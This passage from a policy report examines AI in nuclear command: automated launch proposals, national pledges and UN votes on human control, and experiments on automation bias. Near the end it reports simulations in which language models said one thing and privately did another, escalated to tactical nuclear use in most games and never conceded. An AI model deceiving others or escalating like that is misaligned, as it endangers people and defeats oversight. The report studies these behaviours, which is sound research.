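The result for members of parliament matters most because they are closer to real decisions, but it is also the most puzzling. The members were less willing to cross the line even though they thought a Russian strike no more likely. According to the commitment argument, they should have been deterred because they believed the threat more. The nine-point difference among 117 members is a net shift of only ten or eleven people. The p-value is about 0.02, so a difference this large would appear in about two in a hundred such studies if automation had no effect.

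Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, since nobody can bargain with it, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome. The members may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the study did not test either.

The experiment's design limits what it can show. Participants learned that the system existed and was running, which a real government would struggle to establish. The automated version also included an extra public announcement by Putin, which may itself have added credibility. The members of parliament could compare both versions, which nobody can do in a crisis, although the study cites work suggesting that such designs are sound. They were not nuclear specialists, and answering a questionnaire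 differs from making a cabinet decision while Russian troops advance on Tallinn. The experiment tested one country's reaction to one aggressive threat, so it does not show whether an automatic system would deter a surprise attack on its owner.

In the research, a vaguer threat was less credible and less effective than either explicit threat, automated or not. Putin could therefore gain some leverage by making a threat explicit without automating it.

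In their August 2026 article, Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest". Belief in the threat did not change among members of parliament, and they take this as a sign that automated threats may be hard to make credible. They still think NATO should rehearse its response to such a threat, but never build an automated launch system itself. The article puts the rise in belief among the public at over 13 points, but the research paper gives 12.3.

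More credible threats might not make a crisis safer. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other highly credible. This is weak evidence about human leaders, but it points to a limit of the worked example, which assumes the target can only attack or stay at home. A real target could also respond with an automatic threat of its own.

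### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019) made the best-known call for an automatic system in the United States. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, they argued that hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles could leave the president too little time to respond. One engineer they quote expects a hypersonic cruise missile to arrive perhaps six minutes after launch. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, pick one of the responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces. This goes further than Perimeter, as they acknowledge, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming attack.

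They also considered building forces better able to ride out an attack, striking first if intelligence showed an attack was imminent, and placing missiles near adversaries to put them under equal time pressure. They saw drawbacks in all three. Riding out an attack would mean accepting many American deaths and perhaps losing the country's leaders. They conceded that AI "is no panacea" and wrote that their main concern was the shrinking time to respond, not this remedy.

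Their *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks five years later, gave more detail. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the planned response that best fits the attack under way. In automatic mode, it would select that response and authorise the launch. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary. Several algorithms of different design would have to confirm that an attack was real, and people would step in if the results conflicted.

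The manual mode has some merit. The two men write that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and might decide better if they had thought about the options beforehand. But the peacetime meeting, perhaps with some decision support, would be enough to provide that benefit, and a human would still decide.

### Replies to the proposal

Within a month, the weapons analyst Luke O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019), pointing out that the United States always has missile submarines at sea, which no surprise attack on Washington could disarm. If the worry is that nobody would survive to give them orders, the country could use mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight, or sealed letters like Britain's. He also doubted that the new weapons change much. Russia's Avangard glide vehicle, for instance, is slower over a long distance than an ordinary intercontinental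 missile and so gives more warning.

Automation would not solve the timing problem. Even if software cut the assessment, conference, briefing and president's deliberation in Blair's timetable to nothing, detecting the launch, formatting the order and unlocking the missiles would still take about five and a half minutes. The first silo missile would barely leave its silo before an incoming missile with a six-minute flight time landed. A stealthy cruise missile that the sensors missed would not trigger the system.

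An automatic launch also cannot be undone. People rejected the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, but nobody could do so in automatic mode. Several algorithms that receive the same false data may all make the same mistake. O'Brien expects the data to be least reliable when they are most needed, because an adversary will feed the sensors misleading signals before a war and attack them once it starts. The system is supposed to solve the problem of too little time for a human decision, but if the algorithms disagree, the decision returns to people who have even less time than before.

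Even if an automated system were perfectly reliable, the state that built it would have to convince its adversary that it was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz observe that no state would hand over the source code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. A public announcement would put the leader's reputation at stake, and spies might confirm it, but a government that was bluffing would make the same announcement. The proposed switch adds to the difficulty because a president who can set the system to automatic can presumably set it back, and an adversary who knows this may press on and wait for the president to lose nerve. Removing the switch would make the threat more credible, but it would also make a mistake impossible to stop.

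The Russian-language outlet RTVI reports on an article in the journal *Survival* by the political scientist Nathan Orlando, who opposes letting AI decide on a launch but argues that attackers will be more cautious if they suspect that retaliation might be automatic. If he is right, a state can get some of the deterrent benefit without building an automated system, which weakens the case for building one. But suspicion could also persuade a frightened opponent to attack the command system early.

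### Which doctrines make automation attractive

The commitment argument matters most for a state that wants to coerce others with nuclear threats. Russia in the Estonia scenario is the obvious case, because few people would expect it to risk destruction over someone else's territory. Schwartz and Horowitz think such a threat would be easier to believe from a leader losing a war, or from an autocrat known to distrust the military.

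Pakistan also needs its first-use threat to be believed, but it doesn't need a computer to create the risk that Schelling described. Once short-range weapons are near the front, India cannot be sure that Pakistan's leaders would keep control of them. The United States has a similar credibility problem when it promises to risk nuclear war for its allies. Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, reckoned that 5% credibility was enough to deter the Russians but that the Europeans needed 95% to feel reassured. Automating the threat might make it more credible to Russia, but allies would hardly feel safer if a sensor fault could start a war on their territory.

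A state that fears a strike on its leadership has a separate reason to automate, because the opponent then doubts its ability to retaliate rather than its willingness. The guests in the ChinaTalk interview argued that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. This overstates Russia's need, since Russia has mobile missiles and reserve command posts that could survive an attack. The argument fits North Korea better, and the automatic strike threatened in its law might deter an attack on Kim Jong Un even if the threat is a bluff.

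The case for automation is weak when a state threatens only to retaliate for a nuclear attack. Few attackers would count on China to show restraint after nuclear weapons had exploded on its soil, so China gains more from hiding its missiles than from automating their launch. India is a partial exception because it threatens massive retaliation even if Pakistan uses one small nuclear weapon against Indian troops, and Pakistan might doubt that India would risk the destruction of its own cities by carrying out that threat. Britain and France do not rule out first use, but an automatic trigger would not suit their deliberately vague thresholds.

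A state that clearly promises human control gives up whatever deterrence it gets from being suspected of automation. That loss is small for Britain or China. It would be larger for Russia, whose 2026 pledge is vaguer and still allows others to suspect automation.

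## Comparing the pledges and the votes

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised human control, but their promises do not cover the same stages. The table shows which stages each state's recent or most specific wording covers. A dash means that the quoted texts do not mention a stage, which is weaker evidence that a state might give up human control there than an explicit refusal to keep it would be.

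| State | Key words | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out | Ending nuclear use | Weapon systems in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (2024) | – | Yes | – | – | "All relevant weapons systems" |
| France | "human control and involvement" (2022) | Critical actions | Taken for granted | Critical actions | – | – |
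| Russia | A "decisive role" for people (2026) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Human control is "an important constraint" |
| United Kingdom | "human political control" (2022) | Critical actions | Yes | Critical actions | – | – |
| United States | "informing and executing the President's decisions" (2026) | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 text with China | Yes | Yes | Separate policy on "human judgment" |
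| India | A decision that "should be taken by humans" (2026) | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| Pakistan | "must remain under human control" (2026) | Only through REAIM | Yes | Only through REAIM | – | – |
| North Korea | None | – | – | – | – | – |
| Israel | None | – | – | – | – | – |

The only commitment common to all seven pledges is that a person decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Only Britain, France and the United States have clearly promised, in their own words, to keep human control of the stages before and after that decision. Their promises are close to being a single promise, because the three governments wrote the wording together in 2022.

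The pledges do not follow the pattern that decision time would suggest. China and India plan to wait until they have been attacked, so they could promise human control over early warning without giving up much, but neither has done so. The United States keeps the option of launching under attack, yet its pledge is the broadest and the only one that mentions ending nuclear use.

### Israel

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, and it has declared no nuclear doctrine. It has also made no known pledge to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. That pledge would amount to admitting that it has them, so the lack of one is not evidence of how Israel uses AI.

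Israel could still support the principle of human control for other states without saying whether it has nuclear weapons itself. Australia, which has none, called at the UN in 2025 for human judgement and conscience to constrain any decision to use them, and Israel could make the same statement. Israel's policy of ambiguity explains why it has no national pledge, but it doesn't explain why Israel voted against human control at the UN a few weeks later.

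### What resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico started consultations on a resolution about AI in nuclear command in July 2025. *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly's record of the draft, lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the first sponsors alongside Mexico. The Assembly adopted the text on 1 December as resolution 80/23.

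In the resolution, the UN General Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until the weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" this control, and to rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. The states are to tell relevant forums how they do this, but only voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

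The resolution's demand for human "control and oversight" applies to whole systems, so it is broader than any of the national pledges. A program that reroutes messages around a jammed link, for example, does so without a person approving each change. The resolution does not define "control" or "oversight", so it is unclear whether such a program meets the demand. It might be enough that an operator can switch the program off.

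The request for published doctrines may cover only five of the nine nuclear-armed states, because the NPT reserves the term "nuclear-weapon States" for the five nuclear powers it recognises. That reading would exclude India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, although India calls itself a nuclear-weapon State. The demand does not specify which states it applies to, so it covers all nine.

The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the opponents as the United States, Britain, France, Russia, North Korea, Israel, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour.

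The First Committee, which handles disarmament, had approved the draft by 115 votes to 8, also with 44 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) dates that vote to 6 November, but three of the opponents made a joint statement after voting, and it is dated 31 October.

### The reasons governments gave

France delivered that joint statement, *Explanation of vote* (2025), for itself, Britain and the United States. The three countries said that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, and repeated their commitment to human control over all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The Trump administration had thus endorsed the 2022 wording by October 2025, seven months before it put its own version into its report to the NPT conference.

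Their complaint has some substance. The resolution mentions benefits, but mainly for verifying disarmament and reducing risk, and it contains nothing about better early warning, which the US Congress wants AI to provide. Other governments had the same reservation but did not vote against the resolution. Australia wanted more balance between risks and opportunities but supported the text, according to the UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record. Switzerland also voted in favour, although it said the text could have done more to show how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). Japan abstained for a similar reason. A lack of balance can explain a reservation or an abstention, but the three governments that complained must have had a further reason to vote against.

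Russia announced its opposition the day before the vote and urged other delegations to join it. It objected to separating AI in nuclear command from the wider military balance, and wanted talks on the subject held mainly among states with nuclear weapons. It also called the initiative premature because governments do not agree on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, so any commitment could be interpreted in many ways. That is a fair criticism, but it applies equally to the "decisive role" for people that Russia promised a few months later.

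India, which abstained, made almost the same point about undefined concepts and said that the subject needed more discussion.

According to a summary by RSIS, a think tank in Singapore, Pakistan objected that the resolution left out dangers that AI creates outside nuclear command and overlooked differences in how states manage these systems and what they disclose about them. The first point fits Pakistan's worry that India could use AI to find Pakistani weapons.

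RSIS reports that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but Russia and the Western three gave different reasons, so this is not very informative. China's comments on another resolution in the same debate are more helpful. It objected to making nuclear transparency a uniform standard and said each country should decide for itself what to disclose. That objection applies directly to a request to publish doctrines on AI in nuclear command, even if China does not object to human control.

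North Korea and Israel do not appear among the governments that explained their votes on this text, according to the campaign group Reaching Critical Will's record of the session, *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Both spoke on other nuclear resolutions. North Korea rejected any discussion of its nuclear status, which may be enough to explain its vote. It could also have read a resolution against systems that start nuclear use on their own as a criticism of its law on automatic strikes.

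### Why promise human control and vote against it

Britain, France and the United States had accepted an international text on the same subject, the Blueprint for Action, only a year earlier. It came from the second REAIM summit on the responsible use of AI by militaries, held in Seoul in September 2024. GZERO Media's *What We're Watching* (2024) reports that about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted the non-binding document, which includes a promise of human control over nuclear use. Pakistan also adopted it, but China and India did not.

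The nuclear clause in the Blueprint follows wording that Britain, France and the United States wrote in 2022. By endorsing the Blueprint, the three countries persuaded dozens of others to adopt their formula, including the word "critical", which lets each government decide which actions require human involvement. Resolution 80/23 quotes the formula in its preamble and attributes it to Britain and France, but its demand uses Mexico's wording, which is not limited to critical actions.

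A change of government explains part of the American vote, because the Biden administration endorsed the Blueprint and the Trump administration opposed the resolution. It cannot explain the British and French votes, because Keir Starmer and Emmanuel Macron were in office on both occasions.

A government could endorse the Blueprint without publishing anything, but voting for resolution 80/23 would have meant supporting a call for doctrines that show how human control works in practice. Diplomats could then have asked that government every autumn where its doctrine was. A state that keeps its launch procedures secret probably finds that request harder to accept than the principle of human control.

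The votes on single paragraphs support this reading. At the UN, a delegation that dislikes part of a resolution can ask for a separate vote on that part. Reaching Critical Will reports that the United States, Britain, France and Russia asked for votes on this text, and it gives separate results for only two paragraphs. One described technical failings of AI, such as hallucinations, and passed the Assembly by 104 to 7, with 47 abstentions. The other put the subject on the agenda for 2026 and passed by 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, so eight governments opposed even discussing the matter again.

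There was no separate vote on the demand for human control. Any of the four could have asked for one and voted for that paragraph, which would have shown that they objected only to the rest of the text. They may have thought the demand too broad, or may not have wanted to support any part of the text.

The resolution's connection with disarmament was another obstacle. It begins by calling the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, and all its requests apply "pending" that elimination. Mexico also linked it to disarmament when presenting it. States that intend to keep their nuclear weapons for decades may accept such language in principle, but they rarely welcome it in a text about how to operate those weapons.

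Mexico tried to win over the nuclear-weapon states. Switzerland praised it for narrowing the text to gain more support, while Egypt regretted that the draft had lost much of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. RSIS argues that these states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. That seems right, because a vote in favour would have imposed no legal duty on anyone.

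### Does doctrine predict the vote?

China and India, the two states with a policy of no first use, both abstained, while most of the other nuclear-armed states voted against. Pakistan also abstained, although it relies on the threat of first use, so the votes are weak evidence that a no-first-use policy makes a state more willing to accept human control.

Nine states are also too few for a strong conclusion. They form 36 possible pairs, and three of those pairs lie within the group of three that abstained. If first-use policy had nothing to do with the vote, the chance that both no-first-use states would end up in that group is

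3 ÷ 36 = 1/12

or about 8%. That is suggestive at best, and it assumes that each state made up its mind independently, which they did not. Britain, France and the United States explained their votes in a single statement. If they count as one voter, there are seven voters and the chance rises to 3 in 21, or 14%. Israel often votes with the United States and North Korea with Russia. Counting each of them with its partner leaves five voters and a chance of 3 in 10.

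With only nine states, anyone who tries enough explanations after the vote will find one that fits. Regional rivalry, for example, fits far better than no first use does. China, India and Pakistan, the only three to abstain, are neighbours with disputed borders, and there are 84 ways to pick three states out of nine. Rivalry may have played a part, since neither India nor Pakistan wants to look less responsible than the other, but the fit alone does not show that it did.

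Comparing several votes is a better test. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, by 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions, and one on autonomous weapons, by 164 to 6 with 7 abstentions. The United Nations names every state that opposed them or abstained, so every other member either voted in favour or did not vote.

| State | First-use policy | AI in nuclear command | Military AI in general | Autonomous weapons |
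|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | No first use | Abstained | For or absent | Abstained |
| India | No first use, with an exception | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |
| Pakistan | First use possible | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent |
| France | First use possible | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
| United Kingdom | First use possible | Against | For or absent | For or absent |
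| United States | First use possible | Against | Against | Against |
| Russia | First use possible | Against | Against | Against |
| North Korea | First use possible | Against | Against | Against |
| Israel | None declared | Against | Against | Against |

The United States, Russia, North Korea and Israel opposed all three resolutions. They seem to resist UN rules on military AI in general, which is enough to explain their votes on nuclear command without reference to nuclear doctrine. *A New World Order Requires Bold Action* (Bjertén and Varella, 2025) quotes the American delegation's argument that deciding the future of AI at the UN would be "a gross violation of national sovereignty". The United States had voted for the general resolution in 2024, and its nuclear doctrine did not change between the two votes.

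Britain and France opposed only the nuclear resolution, which fits their habit of not supporting resolutions on nuclear disarmament. In their joint explanation with the United States, they listed five others that they could not support in the same session, on subjects ranging from the humanitarian consequences of nuclear weapons to a legal opinion of the International Court of Justice. The three states regularly ask for recorded votes on such texts. A need for speed explains the British and French votes much less well. Their submarines allow them to wait, so they should have been the easiest to persuade to accept human control.

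Habit also helps explain the abstentions. India and Pakistan abstained on the resolutions about the court's opinion and about the ethics of nuclear weapons, which the Western three voted against. Governments that have nuclear weapons but want to keep good relations with the non-aligned countries that support most of these texts often abstain. North Korea also belongs to the Non-Aligned Movement, but it voted no.

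China and India both pledge no first use, but they vote differently on other nuclear questions. Japan sponsors a yearly resolution on steps towards a world without nuclear weapons. In 2025 China voted against it, alongside Russia and North Korea, while India, Pakistan, France and the United States abstained. China called the text unbalanced and politicised, and objected to a new phrase about the three states with the largest arsenals. India objected to passages on nuclear material and the test-ban treaty.

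Membership of the NPT sometimes matters more to a state's vote than its doctrine or alliances. According to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all voted against two paragraphs in a resolution on the Middle East. Pakistan said it objected to the paragraphs' call for every state to join the treaty. The four states agree on little else, but none accepts the treaty's division of the world into five legitimate nuclear powers and all other states.

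Alliances have less influence than the joint statement suggests. Australia and Japan both depend on American nuclear protection, but Australia voted for resolution 80/23 and Japan abstained. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, which have no nuclear doctrine, voted against it. Only Argentina, Israel and the United States opposed a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so the Argentine government's closeness to Washington is the most likely reason for its vote against 80/23.

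Doctrine may still have influenced some of these positions indirectly. A government that wants many nuclear options has more to lose from publishing rules for its command system, which could be one reason for American and Russian resistance. But this effect cannot be isolated from the votes alone. The six votes against can be explained without first-use policy, which is only one of several possible reasons for the Chinese and Indian abstentions.

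Doctrine's influence is easier to see in what a state proposes. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) reports that India has sponsored a resolution called "Reducing nuclear danger" since 1998 and calls for taking nuclear weapons off high alert. A country that plans to retaliate only after an attack would give up little by doing so. The United States, Britain and France asked for a vote on India's text in 2025, and the Assembly adopted it by 117 to 50. It met much more opposition than resolution 80/23, and its subject is closer to what doctrine determines, which is how quickly a state can fire.

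All these votes except the American vote of 2024 come from a single session, and governments can change sides, as the United States did on military AI.

### From one resolution to several forums

The Assembly had asked states to work out common understandings in meetings of treaty members and other forums. At the first opportunities in 2026, the nuclear-armed states reached little agreement.

The third REAIM summit met in A Coruña, Spain, in February. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the summit's declaration. China was keeping to its earlier position, though it sent a delegation to explain a concept of "human-centered" military AI. The United States was reversing course, since it had endorsed the Blueprint in Seoul. However, it did not abandon the nuclear part of its pledge, which it repeated in May.

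All five recognised nuclear-weapon states belong to the NPT, whose review conference took place in April and May. China, France, Russia and the United States each referred to human control in their national reports. NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so an agreed sentence on AI would have had the consent of all five states, which resolution 80/23 did not have. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that Japan's resolution of October 2026 records that the conference ended without consensus.

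That failure is weak evidence about states' positions on AI, because a single objection on any subject can block the whole document. But it means the five still have separate promises with different scopes. Even a successful conference would not have bound India, Pakistan or Israel, which never joined the treaty, or North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

In June, governments and non-governmental organisations met in Geneva for three days to discuss military AI. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) calls it the first gathering of its kind under UN auspices. The Assembly had arranged it through the general resolution on military AI, which Britain and France did not oppose, so the two countries could discuss AI in conventional warfare there without accepting the disarmament language of resolution 80/23.

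The subject returned to the First Committee in autumn 2026, as the Assembly had decided. India used the debate to endorse the general principle that humans should decide on nuclear use. Drafters who want India's or China's support have to choose how much a resolution should cover. A resolution limited to the decision to use nuclear weapons would match what seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have already said, so they could vote for it without changing anything. One that also covers warning and planning would address the stages where AI is most likely to be used, but only Britain, France and the United States have clearly accepted human control there, on condition that they decide what counts as critical.

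The same committee approved Japan's resolution in late October by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. Voting patterns on nuclear disarmament had changed little in a year. China, Russia and North Korea again voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

A strict rule on AI would meet the least resistance among the parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, often called the ban treaty. In October 2025 the treaty had 74 parties and 95 signatories, none of them nuclear-armed. In the 2025 debate, Britain, France and the United States said it did not change their legal obligations, and India, Pakistan and Israel said they were not bound by it. The treaty's review conference in December 2026 therefore cannot impose a rule on AI on any of the nine nuclear-armed states.

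Members of the treaty banning nuclear weapons could still help keep human control over AI in nuclear command on the agenda. In 2025, the General Assembly's yearly resolution supporting the ban received 119 votes and the resolution on AI in nuclear command received 118, but 45 states opposed the ban resolution and only 9 opposed the AI one. India, Pakistan and Japan voted against the ban resolution and abstained on the AI resolution. Switzerland abstained on the ban resolution and supported the AI resolution. Human control would therefore probably face more opposition if the ban treaty became the main forum for it.

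## Human accountability against crisis flexibility

Seven governments have promised that a person will decide on nuclear use, but that person can fairly be held accountable only if they had a real chance to decide well, which requires time and checks. Leaders in a confrontation also want crisis flexibility, the freedom to choose among responses, move fast and keep an opponent guessing. Checks can reduce that freedom.

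### What accountability requires

A person can be accountable for a nuclear order only if they had the authority to give or withhold it, enough information to judge it, time to think and a real power to refuse. Others also need a record of what that person knew and did. Any of these can be missing even when a human is formally in the loop.

A person lacks authority over a decision if someone else has already made the choice that matters. Lavender, a program Israel used in Gaza to recommend targets, is a non-nuclear example. Early reports claimed that operators had only seconds to approve a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) says that those reports were probably wrong and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, operators who approved strikes were applying a commander's earlier choice about how much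 error to tolerate. In a nuclear warning system, the official who sets the threshold at which a program reports an attack would have a similar hidden influence on the decision.

Leaders can receive faulty information without noticing. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns that they may not know that AI in an intelligence or conventional system has influenced their understanding of events. An analyst might use a language model to summarise reports, and the summary might reach a nuclear briefing with no mention of the model. The leader would then not know to allow for the model's errors.

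Even a leader with several minutes to decide may not have time to check anything. If a program has merged 60 reports into one assessment, a leader with seven minutes has seven seconds per report.

The power to refuse depends on what happens to people who use it. An officer who overrides a correct warning might be blamed for losing the country's missiles, while one who accepts a false warning can say that everybody relied on the system. That should push officers towards compliance. But Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, which would make it easier to refuse to launch. The stronger pressure probably depends on the officer's orders and training.

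To be useful to investigators, a record must include the sensor data, the version of the program and any instructions its users typed, as well as the final screen. Investigators traced a false alarm in 1980 to one faulty chip, but a wrong inference by a machine-learning program may have no single faulty part to find. A nuclear war might leave nobody to investigate, so in practice the record matters most after a near miss, when there is still a chance to prevent the next one.

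### The case for flexibility

People sometimes make fatal mistakes by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. A rule requiring officers to distrust software would have made that mistake more likely. In a nuclear crisis, an accurate program might stop a frightened leader from firing on a false alarm.

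AI could also widen a leader's options. A president whose staff have prepared only a large strike may see doing nothing as the only alternative. Software could adapt a plan in minutes, or show that enough submarines would survive to retaliate the next day. Showing that submarines would survive could do more for safety than any new strike plan, because it would make waiting look less dangerous. Faster assessment would also give the president a few more minutes to decide.

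An opponent could exploit a rigid rule, whereas ambiguity leaves an attacker less certain of the response. If a state announced that it would never retaliate until two independent sensors had confirmed an attack, an attacker would only have to blind one of them. Predictable restraint can also be a disadvantage, at least in simulations. In Payne's simulated crises, the language model GPT-5.2 signalled restraint and usually kept to it when there was no deadline. It lost all four of those games against other models, although it had more nuclear power than its opponents.

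There is also a moral argument for flexibility, which is that strict rules weaken accountability by moving the decision to people who were not there during the crisis. A leader with discretion has to answer for the decision, but one who only applies a fixed rule can later blame the rule, whose writers may have retired years earlier.

Not all of these arguments count against limits on AI. The two-sensor example is a good reason not to publish a mechanical condition for launching, but a government could keep that condition secret and still require that the president know which parts of a briefing came from software and that officers be able to examine the original data.

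AI may also not give decision-makers extra time, because organisations can use the time it saves to do more. Kahn and colleagues report that in the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI tool for targeting, to get information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. The United States attacked thousands of targets in a short period. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that commanders have less opportunity to deliberate when they measure success by the speed and scale of targeting. The comparison is imperfect, because a president facing a nuclear alarm has no such reason to hurry through a list of targets. But planners who know that assessment takes one minute instead of four may shorten the timetable.

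### The case for strict limits

Advocates of strict limits doubt that a leader would use this freedom well with only minutes to decide, because software can narrow the options the leader considers. If a program lists a limited strike, a larger strike and a full-scale one, the limited strike looks moderate, and waiting is not on the list. The leader could ask for other options but may not think to. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decisions, argues that AI decision support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

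Responsibility can also be spread so thinly that nobody holds it. Shanahan writes that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, and that many other military networks feed into them or could. Suppose each of 100 systems had a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing on a wrong output on a given day, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be

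1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Most such errors would do no harm. But a harmful one might have passed through several programs with different owners before a leader saw it, and each owner could blame the previous one.

This problem has already arisen in conventional war. On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi cites it as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. To assign blame for such an error, investigators have to establish whether it came from old data, the program, a person who should have checked, or all three.

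Human staffs have always framed options and filtered information for leaders. No president in the Cold War could personally check a radar, and nobody thought this excused the president from responsibility. This is a strong objection to the claim that AI creates the accountability problem. AI can still make it worse, because nobody can hold a program to its answer in the way a leader can make a staff officer explain why an option is missing and stand by the explanation.

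A strict limit can also fail by becoming a formality. An officer who has to approve every warning may start approving them without checking, which satisfies the rule but achieves nothing. The likelihood of this depends on how people treat advice from AI.

### Experiments on people who take advice from AI

The most detailed evidence comes from Kahn and colleagues, who tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, the cadet then saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change the answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. The study compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which ran an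 identical experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

| Share of the AI-advice trials analysed | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Automation bias was far less common than its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice from a machine. Both percentages are shares of all the trials analysed, including those where the AI was right, so the first row understates automation bias. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. The figure for algorithm aversion may be too high, because some participants may have kept their answers out of self-confidence rather than distrust of the AI.

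The cadets also changed their answers more often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when they described it as still in testing (4.6%). This extra trust is sensible if the description is true, but it would be hard to justify in nuclear warning, since nobody can test a program against a real nuclear attack.

Israeli personnel showed a similar distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a replica of an AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 members of the Israeli military. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the system's recommendations reduced this aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.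 The Australian Army Research Centre, after simulations of ethical battlefield decisions, also questioned the assumption that people always give an AI's output some weight.

Other evidence points the other way. *AI-nuclear integration*, the summary of an undergraduate thesis, describes the experiment most like a real nuclear alarm. Participants were put in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov in 1983, with an AI reporting a probable attack, and they showed automation bias. However, a student's survey experiment is weak evidence about trained officers. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) describes Wharton research in which users of language models spent less and less time checking results and relied on the AI even when they knew it was wrong. The users were not soldiers, but the findings may still be relevant to presidents, who may not be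 soldiers either.

Researchers have mainly asked more senior officers for their opinions. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depended on technical, operational and oversight considerations. This suggests they would trust some systems more than others, but a survey of attitudes cannot show how they would behave during an alarm.

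These studies do not support the common claim that a human in the loop will approve whatever the machine recommends, but their results are less reassuring about nuclear decisions than they appear. The cadets had looked at the aircraft and reached their own conclusion before the AI gave its advice. A president would usually have no independent first impression, because the warning system would supply the first information. Kahn and colleagues also left the harder rounds out of their main analysis because one identifying feature was hidden and participants could not verify the advice, yet those rounds are much closer to a president's situation.

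Algorithm aversion is not a safeguard either. It would help if the program wrongly reported an attack, but it would be dangerous if it led a frightened leader to reject the program's correct finding that an alarm was false.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

A second group of studies tests the advice itself by having language models choose what a state should do. In Payne's study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders over 329 turns. Each turn, the models stated an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had stated. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since replaced all three models with stronger ones.

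At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minor gesture to surrender. All-out nuclear war was much rarer than tactical use. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a random accident built into the simulation made its move more extreme than intended. In one of those two games, GPT-5.2 had described the strikes it chose as "strictly limited".

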